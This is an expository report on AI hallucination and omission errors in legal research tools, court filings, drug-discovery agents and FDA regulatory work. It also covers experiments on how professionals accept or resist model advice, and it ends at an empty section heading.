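Companies that sell legal databases have added chatbots that use retrieval, and some advertised them as free of hallucinations. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* puts the study's hallucination rates at 17–33% of all questions asked. The vendors have since replaced the models behind these products, so the figures can't serve as current error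 rates, although the ways in which retrieval fails have changed less.

A typical system splits its documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way and gives the model the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. This usually finds passages on the right subject, but it is a poor way to tell whether a passage is binding law.

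Suppose a lawyer in an invented state asks how long a landlord has to return a tenant's deposit. The answer is 30 days, or 60 if the landlord has sent written notice of damage.

The tool may retrieve the wrong document, such as a neighbouring state's statute that uses almost the same words but allows 14 days. The model reports that passage accurately and links to the statute, which does say 14 days, so the lawyer will notice the problem only by checking which state passed it.

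The tool may also give an outdated rule. If a time limit was 45 days until last year, decades of court decisions will contain the old number and few will contain the new one. In the Stanford audit, LexisNexis's tool applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Lawyers guard against this with a citator, a database that records how later courts treated each decision.

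A real source may not support the claim attached to it. A judge might write that a landlord "had 90 days, on his reading of the statute", then reject that reading two pages later. A tool that retrieves only the first passage could cite the case for a 90-day limit. A lawyer who looked up the citation would confirm that the case exists, but would have to read it to find the mistake.

Finally, the answer may leave out an exception. The answer gives 30 days and cites the right section of the right statute, but the rule about written notice is in a later section, which the system stored as a separate passage and did not retrieve. Although every sentence in the answer is true, the client will sue a month too early if the landlord sent notice.

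| Error | Does the source exist? | Does it say what the answer says? | How a lawyer can find the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong document | Yes | Yes | Check the jurisdiction and subject |
| Outdated rule | Yes | Yes | Use a citator |
| Unsupported claim | Yes | No | Read the cited source |
| Missing exception | Yes | Yes | Read the surrounding law |

A reader who opens the link and looks for the quoted words will catch only unsupported claims. Citations help careful readers, but they can also make an answer look already checked. Similar failures can occur in a hospital, where a summary tool may take a patient's medication list from a note that a later note corrected.

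Evaluations from 2026 suggest that the remaining errors are of this harder kind. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a test by Harvey, the company behind the Legal Agent Benchmark, in which models wrote briefs using real case law. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, conceded points the client didn't need to concede, and dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The last two failures involve no false statement, and only a lawyer who knows the case would recognise them. The Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers a free tool that checks citations against more than 18 million in its collection. The tool can flag an invented case, but it doesn't test whether a real one supports the argument.

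Specialist tools have also contributed to errors in court. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a product from the publisher of Westlaw. According to the legal data company Vaquill (2026), the appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

### A database of court cases

Damien Charlotin, who teaches at the French business school HEC Paris, started collecting court decisions about AI hallucinations in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. The number of cases he had identified rose from 129 around May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*) to 1,545 in early June 2026 (TinyApps, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations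 in legal filings*, 2026).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which the court discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He makes some exceptions for cases where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He finds cases through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and label the details. Coverage is best for the United States, where court documents are easier to obtain.

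Most of the filers are not lawyers. Vaquill downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and found 1,492 American entries, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The pattern is similar in the United Kingdom, where the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that when the list had 100 entries, 64% involved people without a lawyer and 18% involved lawyers or law firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. People without legal training have more to gain from a chatbot but are less able to check its output, because they often lack access to paid databases and may not know that citators exist.

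Sanctions are usually modest. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction such as a suspension or a referral, and 158 record a sum of money. The median sum is $3,000 and the largest, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, is $110,204.38. These sums can include the other side's legal fees. Many entries record only a warning. Judges have repeatedly said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had been honest once the problem came to light. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported, and the court called this a cover-up.

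The database provides little evidence about which tools are most dangerous. In 466 of the 587 entries, the tool is listed only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT appears most often among the rest, but it is also one of the most widely used chatbots. Roughly 30 to 40 entries name products sold to lawyers.

The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, and the fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He also offers a citation checker, so he would have a commercial interest in making the problem seem larger. His explanation fits the benchmark results, but some of the fall may be temporary because recent decisions take time to find. American entries involving lawyers had also reached 361 by mid-October 2026, compared with 207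 in all of 2025.

Definitions also affect these totals. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism of at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, which includes undisclosed AI use of any kind. In one case, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot for a victim's statement that would "make a judge or reader weep", which is misconduct whether or not the statement contained anything false. Lee's list also includes suspected and disputed cases.

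### How the errors got through

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury suit against an airline, is the best-known of the court cases. One of the plaintiff's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research and cited several decisions it had invented. He later said he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief. LoDuca relied on Schwartz and didn't read the cited cases. Either lawyer could have found the error by searching a legal database.

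Avianca's lawyers, who had a reason to look for weaknesses in the other side's filing, searched for the cases and told the court that they could not find them. Schwartz's own check had failed because he had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it had wrongly answered yes. When the judge ordered copies, the two lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had generated. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the cases after receiving clear warnings.

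Lawyers can now encounter AI answers without opening a chatbot. In 2026 a senior crown prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The reference apparently came from an AI response shown during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". Looking up the case would have prevented the error, but a chatbot ban would not have.

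*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five episodes in which AI-generated text or citations ended up in official or quasi-official documents. In Australia, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report, published in mid-2025, cited academic works that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

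Deloitte's writers, its internal reviewers and the department's staff all had a chance to catch the false references. Searching a library catalogue for the titles would have taken minutes. But each group could assume that an earlier one had checked, and the references supported an argument that seemed reasonable, so nobody had a reason to open them. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem because the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system, and refunded the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations still stood. That may be true, but readers could no longer treat the footnotes as evidence for them.

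In May 2025 a US commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published an assessment of children's health with more than 500 references. Reporters at the news site NOTUS checked the sources and found that seven did not appear to exist. One was a paper on anxiety in adolescents, and the epidemiologist named as its first author told them she hadn't written it. The White House blamed formatting problems and replaced the report. Officials did not confirm that anyone had used AI, although some references contained a tag that OpenAI's software adds to links.

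Commission staff could have searched for each title and contacted the authors, as the reporters did. The president had given them 100 days to produce the assessment, and checking 500 references at five minutes each takes about 42 hours, or a week's work for one person. That work is easy to skip near a deadline, but it is a small burden compared with having to withdraw a government report.

### Rates and incidents compared

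An audit can give a rate because the auditors know how many notes or answers they examined. The rate applies to one version of one tool, used on one group of patients or questions. It also doesn't measure the resulting harm. The Mount Sinai figures, for example, don't show how many of the flagged statements a doctor believed or whether any changed a treatment.

Incident records show that harm occurs but not how often, and they favour errors that are easy to prove. An error enters Charlotin's database only if someone notices it, a judge discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. Invented cases are far more likely to be recorded than subtler mistakes, because an opponent can prove that a case doesn't exist much faster than lawyers can settle whether a real case supports a point.

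Suppose, for example, that 1,000 filings cite an invented case and another 1,000 misdescribe a real one. If half of the invented cases lead to a published decision but only one in twenty of the misdescribed ones does, the database will contain 500 invented cases and 50 misdescribed ones. Invented cases would look ten times as common, even though the two errors are equally frequent. A fall in the number of entries could therefore mean that models make fewer mistakes, or that their mistakes have become harder to prove.

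More AI errors are publicly documented in law than in medicine because judges explain their decisions in public and name the lawyers. A doctor who finds a false AI-generated allergy entry in a chart corrects it, and patient confidentiality keeps the error private. The scarcity of public medical incidents therefore doesn't show that hospitals have fewer errors than courts.

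## Drug development and regulatory work: tests, inspections and failures

Drug companies keep most of their working documents confidential, so their AI errors rarely become public the way invented court cases do. The evidence comes mainly from tests with known answers, companies' descriptions of their own tools, and one inspection of a small factory in Michigan.

A new drug usually starts with a target, such as a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then modify it to make it stronger and safer. The company tests the result in animals and people, applies to regulators for approval, collects reports of side effects, and writes the instructions its factory follows for every batch. Each stage relies on statements from earlier ones. *Mozi* (2026) gives the example of an agent that picks the wrong form of a protein at the start, which makes the search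 for a molecule worthless however well the agent carries it out. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a review of efforts to find new uses for existing drugs, warns that an invented link between a drug and a protein can make a bad idea look scientifically sound.

### A question about the liver

*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) opens with a chemistry agent that had to find out whether a molecule had a known hepatobiliary side effect (one affecting the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts). *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives a step-by-step record of an agent failing on the same question. That agent ran on GPT-4o and had 29 tools, including one trained to predict side effects.

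The question gave the molecule in SMILES, a notation for writing chemical structures as text. For example, CCO is ethanol, and COC is dimethyl ether, a gas made of the same atoms. The string in the question describes timolol and brinzolamide, two drugs doctors prescribe together as eye drops for glaucoma.

The agent chose the right tool but typed the label "SMILES:" in front of the string, and the tool rejected the input as invalid. The agent treated the string itself as faulty. It tried a second tool, which rewrites SMILES in a standard form, but made the same mistake and got the same error. It then stopped using the structure and asked another language model about "a compound with both isothiazolone and sulfonamide-like structures". The reply was a long general warning that such compounds could be toxic and that liver monitoring would be wise. From this the agent concluded that the answer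 was yes, but the correct answer in the test was no.

The replacement question named neither drug and got the chemistry wrong. Timolol contains a thiadiazole ring, and isothiazolones are a different group, best known as preservatives. The final "Yes" turned a vague caution about a class of chemicals into a claim about two particular medicines. Someone who saw only that answer could not have known that the tool built for this question had never run, though a log of the tool calls would have shown it.

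The error on the liver question was unusual. With the help of a chemistry expert, Yu and colleagues examined 102 errors that the agent made on specialised tasks. More than 99% came from the tools, mainly neural networks that made wrong predictions. The typing mistake in the liver question was the only error with a different cause.

Tools still helped with this kind of work, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on 50 side-effect questions from 44% to 70%. But they lowered its accuracy from 40.5% to 33.8% on graduate-level chemistry exam questions, which depend more on reasoning. Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracts the model from the problem. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may do better.

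### Copying molecules

Newer agents still have trouble passing a molecule to a tool intact. *DrugCoding* (2026) compares an agent built for drug discovery with three general programming agents on the same set of tasks:

| Agent | Failures | Right operations, wrong inputs | Program crashed or output unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrugCoding | 232 | 132 | 58 |
| Codex | 1,040 | 611 | 226 |
| Claude Code | 1,133 | 590 | 367 |
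| Kimi | 1,290 | 573 | 529 |

The middle column covers cases where the agent planned the work correctly but supplied the wrong details, most often a different molecule from the one in the task. These cases make up roughly half of the failures for all four agents. DrugCoding's developers ran the comparison themselves, on the kind of task they had designed it for, so its lead may be smaller in other tests.

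Another experiment suggests that most wrong molecules come from structures that agents write themselves rather than copy from a tool. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) had agents read chemical structures from 424 graphics, then replayed their tool calls to see which structures they had copied and which they had written. Claude Code and Codex had written between 71% and 80% of their wrong molecules themselves. Both copied fewer than 60% of their molecules from a tool, compared with 97–98% for ChemEAGLE, the specialised system the paper presents. The comparison probably exaggerates the risk of agents writing their own structures, because they are more likely to do so when the picture is hard and the tool's result looks wrong.

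These errors are difficult to spot by reading. Software can test whether a SMILES string is valid, but COC and CCO both pass. Someone has to compare the string with the original structure to find out whether it represents the right molecule.

AstraZeneca's chemists use an agent called ChatInvent to design molecules and plan how to make them. *Democratising real-world drug discovery through agentic AI* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) lists ten problems that came up while ChatInvent was being developed. In one, a supervising agent cut off the ends of long SMILES strings when passing them to other agents. Agents also altered file locations, guessed at inputs after new tools were added, and tried to work out chemistry themselves when they should have called a tool.

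The developers dealt with many of these problems by writing stricter instructions, sometimes in capital letters. One error disappeared when they switched to GPT-4o. To fix the shortened strings, they changed the design so that some agents now receive the user's original text instead of the supervisor's summary. This is more reliable than an instruction to copy carefully, because it removes the step in which the copying went wrong. They also run a set of standard questions to catch new faults whenever they change a tool or an instruction. The list of problems doesn't include frequencies, so another company can use it to decide what to test but not to predict how often its own agent will fail. He and colleagues add that occasional misbehaviour remains a challenge as such systems grow.

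### Replaying nine company projects

The closest test to real medicinal chemistry so far used nine past drug company projects, four from GSK, four from Sanofi and one from AstraZeneca. In each, chemists had been trying to improve a promising molecule. For the test, reported in *From Benchmark to Bench*, Llompart, Guner and colleagues (2026) built an agent called MAGI on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They showed it one starting compound and four related ones from each project, with their measured properties, and hid everything the company had made later. MAGI then proposed molecules over five rounds, using software that predicted properties such as solubility to decide which to keep.

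It reached the goal in six of the nine projects. Success depended more on how well the prediction software worked for the molecules than on whether the language model or a separate design program had proposed them. In one GSK project, the target solubility lay outside the range of the predictor's training data. In a Sanofi project on renin, a protein involved in blood pressure, the predictor did poorly on compounds that were not in its training data. An agent that relies on such a predictor can end up with a bad molecule without inventing anything, which fits the large share of tool errors in Yu and colleagues' analysis.

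Even the six successes are predictions, because nobody made or tested the proposed molecules. The same software guided MAGI and evaluated the results. Llompart and colleagues ran each condition only once.

They also asked four chemists 28 questions without telling them which molecules came from the agent. The chemists could not tell MAGI's proposals from compounds the companies had made, and they found its explanations plausible but incomplete. It is reassuring that the molecules looked normal, but this is little evidence that they would work. The chemists' judgment of the explanations matters more to a chemist deciding whether to follow the agent's advice, because a gap in a plausible argument is easy to miss.

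*ToxReason* (2026) gives an example of such a gap. The question was how activating the glucocorticoid receptor, a hormone receptor, leads to fatty liver. In the reference answer, the liver's mitochondria burn less fat and the surplus builds up in the cells. A model with 4 billion parameters named the right receptor and mentioned fat, but left out the mitochondrial steps. It added inflammation, oxidative stress and cell death, which are not in the reference pathway. All three are real forms of liver damage, so a reader checking for plausibility might accept them. Someone choosing a laboratory test from this explanation could measure inflammation and miss the drop in fat burning. A version of the model trained for the task gave all the steps.

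Mistakes at this point can be expensive, because the next step is often an animal study. *TxBench-PP* tests how well agents use laboratory data to decide whether to advance a molecule, hold it, repeat an experiment or stop.

### Side-effect reports and drug labels

Once people take a drug, its maker has to collect and assess reports of harm. These arrive as emails, call notes and medical records, which a model can turn into standard summaries. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, a review, warns that a hallucination in one of these summaries, or in a clinical trial summary, could hide a sign of severe toxicity. It also cites an analysis of 128 studies of ChatGPT in health care, which found less consistent accuracy in clinical pharmacy and pharmacology than in other areas. A safety department can't use either finding to estimate how many of its reports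 will contain an error, and there are no good public error rates for this task.

Measuring them would mean counting omissions as well as hallucinations. Suppose a doctor writes that a patient fainted two days after starting a new tablet and spent three nights in hospital. In the United States, a company generally has 15 days to report a side effect of a marketed drug if it is serious and not already on the label, and a hospital stay makes it serious. If the model's summary mentions the tablet and the fainting but leaves out the hospital stay, it contains nothing false, but the company may still miss the deadline. An audit would also need enough serious cases, because an error rate averaged over thousands of mild rashes could be low even if the model often made mistakes on serious cases.

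Models are easier to test on drug labels because the text is public and fixed. *FDARxBench* (2026) has more than 17,000 questions about these labels, and assessors who review generic drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) helped decide which kinds of question matter. Many of the questions require facts from several sections. Others have no answer in the label, and the model should say so. This is much closer to a regulator's work than a quiz on drug names, because a model can get an answer wrong by reading only one section or by adding information that the label doesn't contain.

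### Questions about the rules

In *Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI*, Proestel, Jeng and colleagues at FDA and IBM (2025) tested whether a retrieval tool could answer questions about 711 FDA guidance documents. An analyst wrote 112 questions with expected answers, and three clinical experts graded the answers from GPT-4 Turbo, the best of five models in a first round. About 70% were fully correct, 17% gave only part of what was needed, and 13.4% contained something false or nothing relevant.

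The researchers traced each of the 15 answers in the last group to a cause:

| Cause | Answers |
|---|---|
| The tool retrieved the wrong document | 4 |
| The tool retrieved the wrong part of the document | 4 |
| The tool misread the document's text, for example in a table | 3 |
| The model worded the answer poorly or confusingly | 3 |
| The model made a clearly false statement that the text did not support | 1 |

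Proestel and colleagues call only the last of these a hallucination, so their hallucination rate is about 1% of all questions. If false answers with other causes count too, the rate could be as high as 13%, depending on how many of the 15 answers were false rather than irrelevant. The cause makes no difference to a company that acts on a wrong answer, but it matters to the engineers because a better language model would not by itself fix a search that finds the wrong page.

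Results also varied with the kind of question. Only one of 26 yes-or-no questions got a bad answer, compared with seven of 26 questions that called for a list. Four more list answers were only partly right. This is a poor result for compliance work, where people often need a complete list of requirements.

The tool cited the right document 89.2% of the time, so the researchers suggest using it to find documents and then reading them. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and a current model would probably do better. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the analyst wrote each question from a document that contained the answer. The test left out guidance on manufacturing.

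The FDA introduced its own assistant, Elsa, in June 2025. In July, CNN reported that three employees said Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, replied that he had not heard those concerns and that staff did not have to use the tool. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could hallucinate. As with other incident records, the employees' accounts do not include an error rate.

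Some of the difficulty is that FDA has published more than 2,700 guidance documents and replaces them as its views change. In 2011, for example, it replaced a 1987 guideline on validating manufacturing processes. A model may still give the old advice, just as a legal research tool applied an overruled test for abortion laws.

FDA regulations bind manufacturers, whereas guidance describes what FDA currently considers a good way to comply, and a company may choose another way that satisfies the regulation. The two cover the same subjects in similar words. A model that presents guidance as regulation can cause months of unnecessary work, and the reverse error can put a company in breach.

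Drug regulations also differ between countries. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common guidelines to reduce these differences, but each regulator adopts them separately. *Sino-US-DrugQA* tested four models on drug regulation in China and the United States. The models answered between 83.21% and 86.43% of the questions correctly, and all four did worse on questions comparing the two countries. A comparison requires the right rule from each country, and it can still fail if a term in one system has no exact equivalent in the other.

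*RegDivergence-101* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell where the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) agree, where they diverge, and where one has no rule on a point. In the last case, a retrieval tool may still return a rule on a related subject, and the model may treat it as the answer.

Virgolin and Haszprunar (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, conclude that specialist development alone did not guarantee better performance in the 2026 EU AI Act Q&A Challenge. The challenge compared five purpose-built assistants with three off-the-shelf systems on 110 open-ended questions about the European Union's AI law, which matters to makers of medical devices as well as to software companies. For each question, experts wrote a model answer and listed the criteria for correctness and the references they expected, so the grading could penalise omissions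 as well as false statements.

Companies that test their own assistants may use a cheaper method. For *RegGuard* (2026), an assistant for pharmaceutical compliance, language models did most of the judging and compliance officers verified the results. AI judges did badly at spotting omissions in clinical notes, so the officers would need to look for missing requirements themselves, including in answers that the judge had passed.

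Each of these tests starts with a question that somebody knew to ask. A person new to the field may not know that a requirement exists, and so won't ask the model about it.

### The Purolea inspection

*Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter (320-26-58) that FDA sent on 2 April 2026 to the owner of a small manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan. The company made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. In October 2025, FDA inspectors found insects, leaves and filth in the factory. Purolea had released products without testing them for harmful microbes and had not tested its ingredients properly. US rules require a drug manufacturer to have a quality unit, which approves or rejects procedures, materials and finished batches. Purolea's unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed the batch records before the products went out.

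The owner told inspectors that she had used AI agents to help the company comply with FDA rules. The agents had written product specifications, procedures and master production records. A specification sets the limits that a product must meet, such as the amount of active ingredient. A master production record is the recipe that workers follow for each batch, so an error in it recurs until somebody corrects it.

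FDA did not object to the use of AI itself. It wrote that "If you use AI as an aid in document creation, you must review" the results to make sure they are accurate and comply with the rules. It treated the failure to do this as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), a 1970s regulation that makes the quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications. An attorney interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) also said the letter did not mean the agency was against AI. According to the trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist, the letter is believed to be the first enforcement action to name misuse of AI as a manufacturing deficiency.

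The inspectors also found that Purolea had sold its products without first carrying out process validation, which is gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably gives a product of the right quality. A company that makes a cream might produce several full-size batches and test samples from the top, middle and bottom of the tank to show that the active ingredient is evenly mixed. Testing a few finished jars is not enough, because the untested jars may be different. The owner told the inspectors that she had not known about the requirement. In FDA's words, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

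The fault was an omission. None of the AI-written documents called for the missing work, so a line-by-line check of them would not have found the problem. The letter quotes no false statements from the documents, though they may have contained some.

Looking up the regulation would not have made the gap obvious either. FDA cited 21 CFR 211.100, which requires written procedures designed to assure a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity but does not use the words "process validation". FDA explains in non-binding guidance that it reads the rule as requiring process validation. An experienced quality manager already knows this, but anyone else would have to read the binding regulation and the guidance together.

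The letter doesn't establish how far the AI was to blame. It gives only the owner's explanation, with the product's name blacked out and no record of the conversation. The agent may never have been asked a question that called for the information, or it may have supplied the information and the owner missed it. The factory also had problems that better documents would not have solved, such as insects. Even so, someone without training who might otherwise have hired an expert can conclude from a complete-looking set of procedures that the legal work is done.

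A better check begins with the list of requirements and looks for the document that meets each one. *ChemTriage* (2026), which used language models to review plans for making chemicals, offers some experimental support for this. When the model had to work through a ledger of requirements, it judged 29 of 30 plans correctly, up from 25, and its wrongful approvals fell from two to none. The sample is small, and these were the plans the researchers used to develop the method. A second round of checking helped much less, changing nine decisions on new plans, five for the better and four for the worse. The ledger helps only if it is complete, so for a drug factory, someone who knows the regulations would have to write or check it.

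This case came to light because the owner told the inspectors she used AI, and other companies may not disclose their use. To estimate an error rate for AI-written manufacturing records, auditors would have to check records from many factories against the full set of rules.

Purolea stopped making drugs, but some of its products were still on the market and within their expiry dates, and FDA asked how the company would verify them. If production resumes, any AI output must be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit. A careful reviewer will catch false statements but will notice a missing requirement only if they already know about it, and Purolea's owner had been relying on the AI for that knowledge. FDA also recommended hiring a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation, which addresses this problem more directly.

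## Controlled experiments: when professionals accept or resist model advice

Experiments can compare what people do with and without a model's help. FDA's inspectors could not make that comparison for Purolea's owner, because they could see only what she had done with her AI agents. In the most informative design, a person answers a question alone, sees a model's answer, and then decides whether to change their own.

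### Two measures of reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used this design to define two measures:

- Relative AI reliance = switches to the model's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right
- Relative self-reliance = right answers the person kept ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong

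Ideally, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both 100%. Low relative AI reliance means underreliance, and low relative self-reliance means overreliance. Both measures exclude cases where the model confirms the person's unaided first answer, because these don't reveal whose judgement the person relied on. Without the unaided answer, researchers can't distinguish a doctor whom the model misled from one who would have made the same mistake alone.

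Average accuracy hides the difference between the two. Suppose a worker answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right, a model gets 90 right, and their mistakes are independent:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worker right at first | 63 | 7 |
| Worker wrong at first | 27 | 3 |

Worker A accepts all of the model's advice, including 27 useful corrections and seven harmful errors, and finishes with 90 right answers. Worker B starts with the same score, adopts only 20 of the corrections, rejects all seven errors, and also finishes with 90. Worker A's relative AI reliance (the share of useful corrections adopted) is 100%, and their relative self-reliance (the share of harmful errors rejected) is 0%. Worker B's figures are 74% and 100%. If the next version of the model makes more mistakes, worker A will repeat all of them.

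Knowing how often people accept advice doesn't help much either. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model gets seven out of ten yes-or-no questions right, and a person accepts seven of its answers and overrides three. The person gets all ten right if the overrides fall on the model's three errors, but only four if all three fall on right answers. Overriding three at random gives 5.8 right answers on average. Schoeffer and colleagues also prove that people who can't tell right advice from wrong will not, on average, beat the model, however often they override it.

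They chose not to ask for an unaided answer first, because many workers see the model's answer together with the task and never form a view of their own. Writing down a first answer may also make people cling to it. The two measures are therefore most informative about people who form their own view before seeing the model's answer.

### When an override pays

In the table above, the worker and the model disagree on 34 of the 100 questions. On a yes-or-no question one of them must then be right, and it is the model in 27 of the 34 cases, or 79%. If the model is right with probability m and the worker with probability w, and their errors are independent, the chance that the model is right when they disagree is

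m(1 − w) / [m(1 − w) + w(1 − m)]

A worker as accurate as the model would be right in half of their disagreements. If the worker in the example, who is right 70% of the time, always kept their own answer, they would lose almost four right answers for every error they avoided. Overriding the model therefore helps only when there is a specific reason to doubt the answer in question.

The cue must also appear at least 3.9 times (27/7) as often in disagreements where the model is wrong as in those where it is right. Suppose a citation to the wrong state's law appears in 60% of the disagreements where the model is wrong and 10% of those where it is right. A worker who overrides the model only when that cue appears rejects 4.2 wrong answers and 2.7 right ones per 100 questions, which raises accuracy from 90% to 91.5%.

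Overriding the model helps less if the worker and the model find the same questions hard, and it cannot help if the worker also errs on every question the model gets wrong. Some errors also come with no cue that the model is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern.

Every mistake also counts equally towards accuracy, however harmful it is. Suppose a doctor suspects a tumour and the model doesn't, and the model is right in 79% of such disagreements. Ordering another test still makes sense if missing a tumour does more than about four times as much harm as an unnecessary test.

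### Citations as a cue

Retrieval tools cite passages, so an obvious way to judge an answer is to check whether the cited passage supports it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how doctors use this cue. They built a retrieval tool, CORA, at the German Cancer Research Center and recruited 46 physicians who treat skin conditions, from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. The doctors marked whether each passage supported the answer, then kept or changed their own.

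Over the 736 decisions, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, 17 after wrong advice from CORA and six even though CORA's answer had matched theirs. They missed about a third of the useful corrections (relative AI reliance was 64.3%) and gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where CORA's advice contradicted it (relative self-reliance was 64.6%). The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting all of its advice.

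Their behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported the answer:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right at first, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When advice appeared to be supported, professionals accepted correct advice more often and resisted wrong advice much less often. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can discuss the right disease or drug but lack the evidence needed to answer the question. Lawyers face the same problem when a cited case is real but doesn't support the claim.

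In the disagreements in the table, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) where the doctor saw support and in 50 of 75 (67%) where the doctor saw none. A lack of support was therefore a warning, but too weak to justify an override by itself. Doctors who saw no support kept their own right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where CORA was wrong (92%), but they also rejected 33 of its 50 right answers.

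The study has several limits. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so a doctor who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more favorably. Only 48 decisions tested whether doctors resisted wrong advice, and the 35% figure has a confidence interval of 17% to 53%. The advice came from Llama-4 Scout, an older open model that a hospital can run on its own computers. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but they might be harder to spot.

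No group received answers without citations. No group reconsidered its own answers without help either, so part of the improvement may come from simply thinking again. The questions also came from the 45% of a larger set for which the search software classified the evidence it found as sufficient. In daily use, people will also ask questions for which the tool's library doesn't hold enough evidence.

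### Agreement as a cue

People may also trust an answer more when two assessments agree. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars but did not work in the trade. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that 75% of the advice was right.

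Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice. About two thirds of those overrides (20.8 of the 30.5 percentage points) rejected correct advice. Random overrides would have done so three quarters of the time, so participants chose only slightly better than chance. Their average accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9% across the four versions of the display, whereas they would have scored 75% by accepting all the advice.

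Half of the participants also saw two separate assessments, one made from the photographs and one from the car's specifications. When the two agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments matched, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Both assessments also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

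Participants saw the advice from the start, so the experiment can't give either relative measure. It also can't show whether people would use a conflict that actually predicted errors. But it gives some reason to doubt that a worker who asks the same model twice will be suspicious enough of the second answer.

### Trials with planted errors

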